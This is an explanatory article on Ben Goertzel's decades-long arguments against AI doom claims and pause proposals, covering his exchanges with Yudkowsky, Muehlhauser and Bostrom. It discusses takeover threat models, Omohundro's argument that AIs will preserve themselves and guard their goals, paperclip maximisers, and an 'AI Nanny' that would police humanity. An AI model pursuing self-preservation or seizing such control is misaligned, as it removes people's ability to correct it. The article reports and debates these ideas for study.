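# Ben Goertzel and SingularityNET against pausing AI: their arguments and how they were received

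## Goertzel, Yudkowsky and the first dispute, 2000–2010

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and leads SingularityNET, a blockchain-based project to build AGI without a central owner. Since 2010 he has publicly disputed the claim that AGI would probably kill everyone, which he associates above all with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since 2023 he has also opposed proposals to pause or slow AI development. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he worries that fear will either push the work underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or hand control of it to a small elite. SingularityNET did not yet exist in 2010, so the positions he took in the dispute's first decade were his own.

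Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason across as wide a range of problems as a person can, including unfamiliar ones. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Much of the dispute is about how long it would take to get from one to the other. In a hard takeoff, an AI of roughly human level improves its own design, the improved version is better at improving designs, and the cycle repeats until it produces a superintelligence, before people can react. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the point with Yudkowsky in 2008, was sceptical. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), he asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering the business plan of a company whose tools improve one another. Hanson wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history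 had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to reliably keep goals that are good for humans. Ensuring reliability is hard because the goals have to stay intact while the machine rewrites itself. Yudkowsky developed the idea in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which opens with praise from Goertzel: "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

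### Webmind and the Singularity Institute

In 2000, Yudkowsky visited Webmind, a New York company that was trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. Goertzel was its chief technology officer. By Goertzel's 2025 account, Yudkowsky came to persuade the company to slow down and maybe stop or, failing that, to think very hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel sees this as part of a decades-long contradiction in which Yudkowsky sometimes claims that only he can build safe AGI and sometimes that anyone who builds it will kill everyone.

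The surviving record suggests a milder request. In *Re: "friendly AI" research* (2000), posted to a mailing list on 24 October, Yudkowsky wrote that he and Goertzel had been trading comments, and that Goertzel was picturing a Friendly AI that would grow in intelligence slowly and work within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense "to overdesign for that scenario". The message does not call for Webmind to stop. Yudkowsky later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that in 2001 he still "didn't say 'Stop'", even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, because he did not feel on a gut level that nature was allowed to kill him. So during the visit he was probably asking for care more than for a halt, which is consistent with Goertzel's "maybe". This reading also makes the contradiction look more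 like a change of mind.

Goertzel's optimism was qualified in those years too. In a January 2001 email to Yudkowsky, which he posted in his online journal, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (2001), he wrote that AIs might well end up indifferent to people. He guessed that even if programmers made the first ones warm and friendly, indifference might become "an inexorable attractor", a state that such minds drift toward wherever they start.

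Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), Goertzel described the torture of taking one's own company bankrupt. He and Yudkowsky stayed in contact. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for the edited book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel dates to 2005 and credits with popularising the term. In 2008 Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and Goertzel's next company, Novamente, provided seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's code.

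Goertzel has described his post at the Singularity Institute in two ways. In 2025 he recalled being "Head of Research" in the early 2000s. In an October 2010 essay, available on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he wrote that he took the title "Director of Research" while the Singularity Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he never directed any other research there. The 2010 account is more reliable because he wrote it only a couple of years after the events and in more detail. It also describes a smaller role, since other people ran the institute's work on Friendly AI. The relationship cooled after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but was still an adviser when he published his attack on the institute's central belief.

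### The "Scary Idea"

Commenters on Goertzel's blog post about his AGI project told him that building AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust. He replied on 29 October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". Goertzel agreed that AGI carried significant risks and in the worst case could wipe out humanity, as could nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI, but he disputed that this outcome was "highly likely" without a provably safe design.

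Goertzel said he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the claim, so he put one together himself from four premises. According to this argument, an advanced AGI that is not provably Friendly will probably go through a hard takeoff. The resulting superintelligence will probably not fit human values, because the great majority of possible minds do not, and it will not keep humans around. Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Within days, users of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started, were discussing the essay in a long thread, *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), mostly under pseudonyms.

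One premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be unfriendly to humans, or just indifferent and willing to reuse their molecules. Goertzel found this "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced. He suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe that discourages a mind from crushing others, but he was no surer of this than of its opposite. A commenter replied that intelligence and empathy may go together in animals because evolution produced both, and that engineers do not build AI by natural selection. By 2025, Goertzel's answer to the premise was that nobody builds AI by picking minds at random.

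Another commenter defended the hopeful view without relying on empathy. He argued that a superintelligence would gain more from endless cooperation with people than from a single act of destruction. The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to support him, since it holds that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the site, pointed out that the principle assumes the alternative to trading is ignoring the weaker party. If the stronger party can easily turn the weaker one into something more efficient, it may gain more by doing that than by trading. That seems right, so the argument for cooperation still needs a reason why the AI would lose more than it gained by converting people.

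The next premise is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly diverge into something with no respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed over the centuries and exist in many forms, and he expected them to keep evolving together with AGI. One commenter on the LessWrong thread objected that human values changed over generations, while an AGI might act in weeks. Another said that Goertzel had misdescribed the worry, and that the main difficulty is getting a roughly human value system into a machine, which most AGI programmers underestimate. The second objection is more damaging because Goertzel agreed with much of it. Elsewhere in the essay he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy" and said that nobody knew how to reduce it to a precise goal. The fact that human values have survived so much change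 is little evidence that a programmer can copy them.

Goertzel was agnostic about whether a hard takeoff was fairly likely once AGI reached a certain level, but he was more definite about the timing. He thought a takeoff very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual, so people would have machines to study first. One critic replied with an analogy to nuclear fission, which allows for such a warning period but implies that it would be of little use. The science of fission took years, but the reaction could do its damage in hours. A Manhattan Project scientist who happened to be in Hiroshima would have been no safer for understanding the bomb very well.

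The last premise is that a hard takeoff from anything short of a provably Friendly design would very probably end badly for humans. Goertzel wrote that he had no strong sense of this probability and suspected it depended on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. A commenter objected that some version of the premise follows from the points about random minds and fragile values, unless designers somehow stay in the safe part of the space of minds by accident. Goertzel's position holds only if designers do better than chance, and in 2010 he had not yet explained how they would.

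Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down held up fairly well. Readers pointed him to Yudkowsky's 44-page paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and a collection of links. One person who read the paper found nothing much like the argument Goertzel had asked for, and later concluded that no such document existed. Another asked where the formulas, variables and probability estimates were. But a third found it odd that Goertzel thought he had to construct the argument himself, since his version matched exactly what the site had been publishing. So Goertzel had understood the argument, even though it had only been published in pieces.

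His appeal to authority held up less well. Goertzel had written that most other knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the institute's view also rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone on LessWrong asked for a reference for Bostrom. A reply pointed to Bostrom's paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warns against AGI that is not friendly. A further reply said that Goertzel urged caution too, and that the question was whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would probably end the human race if no theory of Friendly AI came first. Nobody in the thread produced a statement from Bostrom on this, so Goertzel's claim about him went unsupported there. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the claim much harder to maintain.

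### Proof, or experiment first

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about computation covers a physical machine only if its assumptions about physics are right, and physicists revise those. A proof also needs a precisely stated goal, and "safety" and "Friendliness" are everyday notions that nobody can yet define mathematically. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that he considered a possible path to provable safety, closer to it than anything the institute had made public, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

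Part of this criticism may not address what Yudkowsky meant. One commenter understood him to want proof for a narrower purpose, so that an AI that rewrites itself can first show that the new version will keep the old one's values. On this reading, the designers would need a real understanding of morality before they started, but not a theorem. The physics objection is weaker against that demand, although the goal would still be hard to state. Another commenter agreed with Goertzel that a complete proof was out of reach, but still wanted researchers to work towards one instead of publishing everything and taking no precautions.

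One LessWrong reader argued that even if Goertzel was right, failing to find a course of action known to be good is no reason to take one that is not known to be good. Someone who thinks that safety proofs are impossible and that extinction is a real danger might decide to build nothing. A defender of Goertzel answered that a plan certain to turn out well if it succeeds, but with almost no chance of succeeding, can be worse than one with some chance of succeeding and of turning out well. The reply was that the target is so small that anything less than a proof leaves roughly no chance of a good outcome. That restates the Scary Idea and will not persuade anyone who doubts its premises.

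Goertzel's own plan was to build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, and learn from them. Researchers would study the systems' ethical behavior as well as their thinking, and would work toward a theory of AGI using both concepts and experiments. Humanity would then decide collectively how to proceed. It might build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, or an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race, or, in his words, "maybe we pause AGI development because of the risks". In 2010, then, he considered a pause a reasonable option after the experiments, but rejected stopping before them. The option of a pause is in some tension with his remark near the end of the same essay that the human race is "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress".

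Goertzel expected people who accepted the Scary Idea to object that an early system might go through a hard takeoff during the experiment. He answered only that he did not accept the idea. He worried more about "nasty people" who might take early AGIs and use them for massive destruction. A commenter asked whether that was really a different fear. Another replied that it was, because the world can try to police who gets a nuclear weapon, but if a nuclear reaction might set fire to the whole atmosphere, policing the users is useless and nobody must start one. The distinction is sound, but Goertzel blurred it when he listed, among the things nasty people might do, hastily creating a superhuman AGI "that then does bad things of its own volition", which is very close to what the institute feared.

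### Possible and likely

Goertzel's essay depends on the claim that "pointing out that something scary is possible" is very different from having an argument that it is likely. This point succeeds against the Scary Idea as he defined it, because "highly likely" is a claim about probability, and nobody in the LessWrong thread backed it with an estimate that could persuade an outsider. One participant noticed that most of the others were falling back on a different and more defensible position, that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves a lot of attention if it is bad enough.

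That fallback is the strongest reply he received, and one commenter illustrated it with numbers. In the example, carrying on with AGI is worth one unit of value if all goes well and minus one million if humanity dies, while stopping to work on Friendly AI is worth zero. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, carrying on has an expected value of about minus 9,999. If Goertzel gives the worry only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of extinction falls to one in ten thousand, but the expected value is still about minus 99. On these figures, stopping is the better choice even if extinction is very unlikely.

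Others called this Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the rational bet. The best answer came from a commenter who said that 1 per cent is not a slim chance in that sense, since things with a 1 per cent probability happen all the time. The same commenter added that the other 99 per cent cannot all count as "everything goes fine" and that outcomes of similar probability must be counted separately. Another reader wrote that if not knowing the odds were enough to demand action, it would also justify spending everything on threats such as murderous aliens and killer vacuum cleaners. Goertzel gave no figure of his own. The closest thing to one in the thread was a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5 per cent, far from both "highly likely" and negligible. The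 commenter who cited the poll thought that the people attending were probably among the most worried on the planet.

Goertzel countered that many people die each day and that AGI could help to cure them, so refusing to build it out of speculative concern was like "killing my grandma". According to figures from the thread, about 150,000 people died each day in 2010, and about 6.8 billion were alive. One per cent of 6.8 billion is 68 million, or roughly fifteen months of deaths. So even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, and only people already living counted, a delay of up to about fifteen months would be worth it for each percentage point by which it reduced the risk of extinction. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Bostrom had argued people should, would accept a far longer delay.

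All of this assumes that delay reduces the risk, and Goertzel's defenders made their best argument against that assumption. The commenter's calculation gave stopping a value of zero, as though nobody else would build AGI in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if a careful team goes ahead, *q* the chance if it stops, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *B* the benefit of going ahead. Stopping is right only when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *B*. If careful teams stop and careless ones do not, *q* may be larger than *p*, and then no value of *L* favours stopping. One participant described a U-shaped curve, on which too little rigour ensures disaster and too much ensures that a less rigorous project finishes first. The reply was that the institute, besides holding back its own work, hoped to slow other projects by spreading the warning, which would lower *q*. Nobody in the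 thread had a good estimate of *p* or *q*, and Goertzel, who thought AGI "near-inevitable", had in effect assumed that *q* would stay high whatever he did.

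## A proposal to delay superintelligence and a reply to Bostrom, 2011–2022

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel listed a machine that would watch over humanity as one option among several. He soon turned it into a proposal, first in a popular essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), then in a paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is what futurists call the upheaval they expect when machines become superintelligent. Goertzel's paper was one of 26 responses to an article by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless something prevented it. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or human-level AIs would decide not to develop it. Goertzel described one way people might make and enforce such a decision.

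### The AI Nanny

The nanny would be an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people. In the 2011 essay, Goertzel gave it access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge force of robots, and connected it to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and it would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do so. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. He hoped that by then people would know much better what kind of superintelligence they wanted and how to make it.

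The proposal would delay superintelligence without halting AGI research. The delay could not begin until somebody had built an AGI, which Goertzel thought possible in a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project. He considered a halt unworkable. He expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He also thought that technology was letting people do more and more damage with less money and education, and that regulators were too slow to monitor them.

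Yet the nanny would need some of the cooperation that he thought a halt could not get. Goertzel conceded that installing it would take either closer cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party acting without anybody's permission. He expected governments to cooperate more readily once their leaders saw the risks, but that willingness would also make a treaty to halt research easier. His distinction therefore rests on enforcement. After a single agreement among governments to install it, the nanny would do the policing, whereas a treaty would depend on human inspectors for as long as it lasted.

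Goertzel endorsed the idea half-heartedly. He had come to it "gradually and reluctantly", found it odious, and said he was issuing a "call to brains" and not a call to arms. He answered only "Oops" when he imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took charge. But he did think some form of nanny might well be the best path forward, and he challenged critics to show him a less odious alternative that was at least moderately realistic.

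In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers argued that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it is ready somebody will probably have a more intelligent AI that it cannot contain. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this problem, but Chalmers doubted that such coordination was feasible, and a single breakaway group could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

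Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page. Goertzel answered that a Friendly AI has to keep its goals while radically rewriting itself, whereas a nanny would not rewrite itself much. That removes one large problem, but the nanny would still need the right goals to start with, and he admitted that he had no perfect way of specifying them. He also suggested that the nanny's intelligence might be as far above people's as people's is above apes'. Alexey Turchin, who works on risks from advanced technology, later objected in *Narrow AI Nanny* that Goertzel's nanny was still superintelligent and hard to control, and proposed global surveillance by a narrower AI.

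### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in writing between January and May 2012. He began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) by listing beliefs he thought they shared, including that AGI was likely this century, that it would transform the world and might threaten human existence, and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. He also listed the belief that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, and neither man was proposing a pause.

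Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed about what a superintelligence would want. Goertzel imagined one whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, and called this stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, nothing about this goal conflicts with great intelligence. He also doubted that the machine would ever drop the goal, and cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AIs with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves, gather resources and protect the goal. Goertzel answered that running entirely on explicit goals takes too much computation. He said a real mind must also rely on unconscious processes that interact with the world, and these might make it drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this,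 and said the institute had none for its own view.

Goertzel thought Omohundro's argument held only for a population of AIs competing for resources. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser said he had never thought the argument needed competition. He seems to be right, since a machine whose goal is to make Mickey Mouses will make more of them if it survives and keeps that goal, even if it has no rivals.

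Goertzel had more success with the Scary Idea. He asked the institute to repudiate it, back it with a rigorous argument, or admit it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said publicly that many people at the institute held the view, but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. Goertzel said he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would most probably be destructive to humanity.

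Some readers on LessWrong came away with a lower opinion of Goertzel, and one wrote that his talk of the Cosmos was not precise enough even to be wrong. Another was puzzled that Goertzel kept building AGI, since he had called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value and seemed to accept that human-level AI had a good chance of setting one off. The reader wondered whether Goertzel was almost certain that his own design would produce a good explosion, accepted a significant risk without seeing why it alarmed anyone, or thought that somebody would build AGI anyway and that his version had the best chance of going well.

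The last explanation fits best with his belief that nobody could halt technology. At the end of the dialogue's second part, he wrote that he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could only argue that this was plausible. So he was asking his opponents for a rational argument while proceeding on an intuition himself. He defended the difference by saying that in a democratic society a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping somebody else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. That is often true, but societies make exceptions for dangerous things. A company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it to the public.

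### The reply to Bostrom

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these worries to a much larger audience, and Goertzel replied in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* with *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He wrote that Yudkowsky had already put forward nearly all of the book's main ideas, and that Bostrom had given them the rigour of a good analytic philosopher. In 2010 Goertzel had counted Bostrom among those who rejected the Scary Idea. He now wrote that the book presented the idea more rigorously than anyone at the institute had, but with no stronger arguments.

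He reduced the shared position to six claims:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. People will usually find the course of such a machine very hard to predict.
4. An AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones.
5. Those goals will most likely have little in common with human values.
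6. The human race will quite likely die out as a result, because the machine will care about people no more than builders care about the ants under a construction site.

Goertzel tended to agree with the first four, partly agreed with the fifth and mostly rejected the sixth. So he expected an AGI to lose the friendly goals its makers gave it, and his optimism depended on whatever replaced them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel objected to the words "in principle", arguing that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, for a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, which nobody worries about. He added that "level of intelligence" is not well defined, and that some kinds of mind may suit some kinds of goal. His main objection was that people will build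 the first AGIs, teach them and work with them, and later ones will develop from those, so no AGI will be picked at random from all possible minds. In the 2012 dialogue he had offered a rival "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice.

Both theses could be true. Bostrom's is enough to block the inference that a very intelligent machine must have good goals, because that requires only that bad goals be possible. It doesn't show that bad goals are likely, so Goertzel was right to ask for more. But a link between intelligence and goals helps people only if it favours goals that include their welfare, and he offered no evidence that it does. His intuitions about which goals are too stupid for a superintelligence were not very reliable either. In the dialogue he had doubted that one would devote itself to calculating the digits of pi, and a commenter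 replied that some intelligent people already spend their lives on pi.

### Minds that outgrow their goals

Goertzel also thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky misunderstood intelligence by treating an AI as a reward-maximiser, a machine that always chooses the actions it expects to score highest on a fixed measure. He preferred the idea of open-ended intelligence, which David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels had proposed that year. In this view a mind is a self-organising system that develops in close contact with its surroundings, outgrows what it was before and revises its goals as it does so. Goertzel pointed out that people's goals shift constantly and that economists have struggled to model people as maximising anything. OpenCog had explicit goals, but he expected them to do little more than help the system get started.

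The best-known example of a reward-maximiser is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Each gain in intelligence makes it better at turning matter, including people, into paperclips, and it resists any change to its goal because that would mean fewer paperclips. An open-ended machine might start with the same goal, but as it learned about the world it could develop other interests, as a growing child does, and give up paperclips. Goertzel thought it very unlikely that a massively superhuman intelligence would ever form around such a stupid goal.

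This would rule out one kind of disaster, but it would not make the machine generally safe for people. A mind that can abandon a bad goal, such as making paperclips, can also abandon a good one, such as kindness, and Goertzel was planning to start with good goals. His own model for open-ended growth was evolution, which he called "extremely cruel and wasteful", and one of his examples was the replacement of the dinosaurs by mammals. In 2001 he had guessed that AIs might drift towards indifference whatever their makers did.

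Goertzel wrote in answer that people have not made ants obsolete, and that if people merge with machines gradually, they will be part of whatever comes next. He also suggested building AGIs that are cooperative by nature, since a cooperative system stays open to feedback and is less likely to interpret its goals in absurd ways. This suggestion is the most promising, because people could still correct such a machine. But the machine would have to remain cooperative while it surpassed everything else, which is much the same problem as keeping a Friendly AI friendly. Goertzel did not claim to have solved this problem, and wrote that there had never been any guarantees.

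Open-ended intelligence is also hard to reconcile with the nanny, which has to keep the same goals for 200 years. In 2011 Goertzel had argued that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them, a point close to the one Muehlhauser made to him a few months later about Mickey Mouse. In 2015 he still thought his argument for a nanny had fewer holes than Bostrom's main arguments. He could reconcile open-ended intelligence with the nanny by saying that only minds far beyond the human level outgrow their goals, and that the nanny would be kept below that level. If so, a machine well above human intelligence can hold a fixed goal for centuries, and a paperclip maximiser of that level would still be dangerous.

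Goertzel and Bostrom agreed more about slowing down than the tone of the paper suggests. Goertzel sorted opinions about AGI by whose interests a person has in mind and how much power that person has. If someone could direct all of humanity and wanted to protect it, he wrote, slowing technological development overall would probably be best, and slowing AGI alone would make sense only if AGI was really the greatest existential risk. He recommended that people with ordinary influence balance speed and care, because others would go ahead irresponsibly. He also invoked Max More's proactionary principle, which holds that restrictions on a technology need strong justification that accounts for the benefits lost. He argued that stopping all advanced technology would require a global police state, though he granted that his proposed nanny would be a kind of police state too.

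### From OpenCog to SingularityNET

Goertzel objected most strongly to the idea that a small, select group should build AGI. Bostrom had suggested that an international project might have to isolate its scientists, and that in principle the United Nations could sponsor it on behalf of all humanity and employ a single scientist. Bostrom worded this tentatively, but Goertzel took it as a recommendation and linked it to the Singularity Institute's early hope of creating Friendly AI in secret. He had lived in the Washington area for nine years and worked with government agencies, and he found it extremely hard to imagine a consortium of them carrying out such a plan. He also worried about who would control the group. He quoted Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology, who called the plan "the highway to tyranny" because people with guns and money would end up in charge.

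Goertzel noted that, in practice, large companies such as Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were leading the field. He saw OpenCog as an attempt to move AGI development towards volunteers, universities and start-ups. SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017, had a similar purpose but added a market. It uses a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep together so that no single owner controls it. According to the project's white paper, quoted in Bitcoin Magazine, AI programs on the network can sell their services to customers and subcontract work to one another. The organisation's stated mission is an AGI that does not depend on any central entity and is not restricted to the goals of one company or country, according to *SingularityNET*, a profile on the longevity website lifespan.io. Goertzel told Blockchain News that he wanted to keep AI out of the hands of "confused centralized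 global powerful parties".

The safety case for this approach has several parts, most of which Goertzel had set out in 2015 for open-source AGI. If the system has no owner, nobody can turn it to a private purpose. If the work is open, people everywhere can contribute technical skill and moral judgement, so they are more likely to notice mistakes than a small group. And if many groups build AGIs for different purposes, the machines will have to coordinate, which should stop any one of them from dominating. An article that used SingularityNET as a case study, whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, added that a decentralised market would give AIs the infrastructure to act together and so help them develop into a capable and beneficial AGI.

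The step from many AGIs to a safe balance is the weakest in the argument. Goertzel called it open to debate and only guessed that several AGIs would be safer than one. He had also told Muehlhauser that Omohundro's argument about AIs seeking resources and protecting themselves seemed to hold when distinct AIs compete for resources. A market in which AI programs earn money by winning work closely resembles that competition. Goertzel hoped the machines would partly fuse into what he called a mindplex, a network of minds with less individuality than people have, but a market does not ensure that they will.

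Open development may also help the "nasty people" Goertzel had warned about in 2010. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt, an OpenCog colleague, looked for a middle course, rejecting both throttling AGI development and plunging ahead recklessly. In 2015 he acknowledged that somebody, possibly the terrorist group ISIS, could copy an open-source AGI, develop it in private and use it to make killer robots or an evil superintelligence. He replied that such groups would move much more slowly than the international community of scientists and programmers, which would probably reach AGI first, and that the benefit of having so many people work on the problem outweighed the risk.

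That answer is reasonable while the hard part remains undone, since a terrorist group is unlikely to win a research race. It is much less convincing once the community has succeeded and published the result, because the group then only has to copy and alter it. The honest majority would have AGIs too and might use them for defence, but this works only if defence is at least as easy as attack. In the same paper, Goertzel warned against assuming that about other dangerous technologies. His earlier case for the nanny even rested on the premise that small groups could do ever more damage with ever less skill, and he asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people working with terrorists.

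## Replies to the pause letter and the extinction statement, 2023

In March 2023, after more than a decade of arguing mostly against a belief, Goertzel had a concrete policy to oppose. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March and released a week later, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI research would continue. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including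 those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Steve Omohundro, whose argument about self-preserving machines Goertzel had disputed in 2012.

Goertzel did not sign the pause letter. He gave his first reaction on 30 March in Mindplex's *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4* (2023), saying that he did not see how a six-month pause would get "the corporate honchos and tech bros" to push for a basic income in the poorest countries. Mindplex is a magazine within SingularityNET's group of projects. On 26 April it published his full reply. *Don’t Shut Down AI Development* (Goertzel, 2023) proposed instead that open, decentralised projects should outpace the big companies. In May he repeated parts of the case to the news agency AFP at a technology conference in Rio de Janeiro, and The Star carried the interview as *Expert* (2023).

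SingularityNET as an organisation seems to have taken no position. Its chief operating officer, Janet Adams, spoke to TechInformed for *If no pause then how can we make sure AI is ethical*, an article about the letter. Her quoted remarks are about biased data and the company's marketplace for AI programs, and none is for or against a pause.

### Whether LLMs lead to AGI

Goertzel's main argument was that the signatories were worried about the wrong kind of AI. He wrote that LLMs "are not, and cannot be, AGI" because they lack the necessary cognitive architecture. In his view, they seem general only because their training text covers almost everything people do. An LLM answers a request by combining similar requests and answers from that text, so it does well until the request is really new. He imagined an LLM trained on music up to 1900. Asked to combine West African rhythms with classical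 harmony, it might produce "polyrhythmic Mozart", but it would never invent jazz. He also quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's proposal to train an LLM only on text from before a certain year and test whether it can discover any scientific principle that people found later.

Goertzel thought LLMs were weak at inventive creativity, highly novel situations, and long chains of careful original reasoning. He argued that a system might need all three abilities, plus some ability to act by itself, before it could threaten anyone autonomously. Until then, he thought the dangers of LLMs were roughly those of Reddit or TikTok. He expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to do impressive new things, but it seemed "almost certain" to him that they still couldn't leap far beyond their training data.

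Marcus signed the letter, so doubts about LLMs did not have to lead to Goertzel's conclusion. The Future of Life Institute explained why in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that, whatever people called these systems, they were becoming more powerful, nobody knew the upper limit, and people could already misuse them. One of its examples was a 2022 experiment in which researchers got a drug-discovery model to design chemical weapons. Goertzel discussed what appears to be the same experiment, though he attributed it to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet released at the time. He answered that terrorists have trouble buying chemical weapons, not thinking of them, and that any company asked to make one of the new compounds would recognise a variation on a known agent and refuse. That is reasonable if AI produces only variations on known agents, but whether it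 will is in dispute.

His doubts about reasoning soon looked dated. In a July 2023 interview on the SuperDataScience podcast, *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that LLMs "can't even do high school math". Two years later Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not look up the answers in their training data, and each proof took a long chain of reasoning. The contest differs from Marcus's test because the people who set the problems already know the solutions, and solving them takes much less originality than inventing jazz.

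By 2026 Goertzel gave LLMs more credit. In a debate that year with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that "in their own erratic way" they could do mathematics and even work out new physics theories. But he thought the important part of applying LLMs to mathematics or programming was a loop connecting the LLM to a code interpreter or formal verifier, which keeps its output grounded in reality. Companies also add external memory. He still called LLMs derivative and thought these additions did not go far enough. Developers train a model and then freeze it, because further training tends to make it forget what it knew, whereas a brain keeps learning as it is used. He expected AGI to need that kind of continual learning and to include an LLM as one component.

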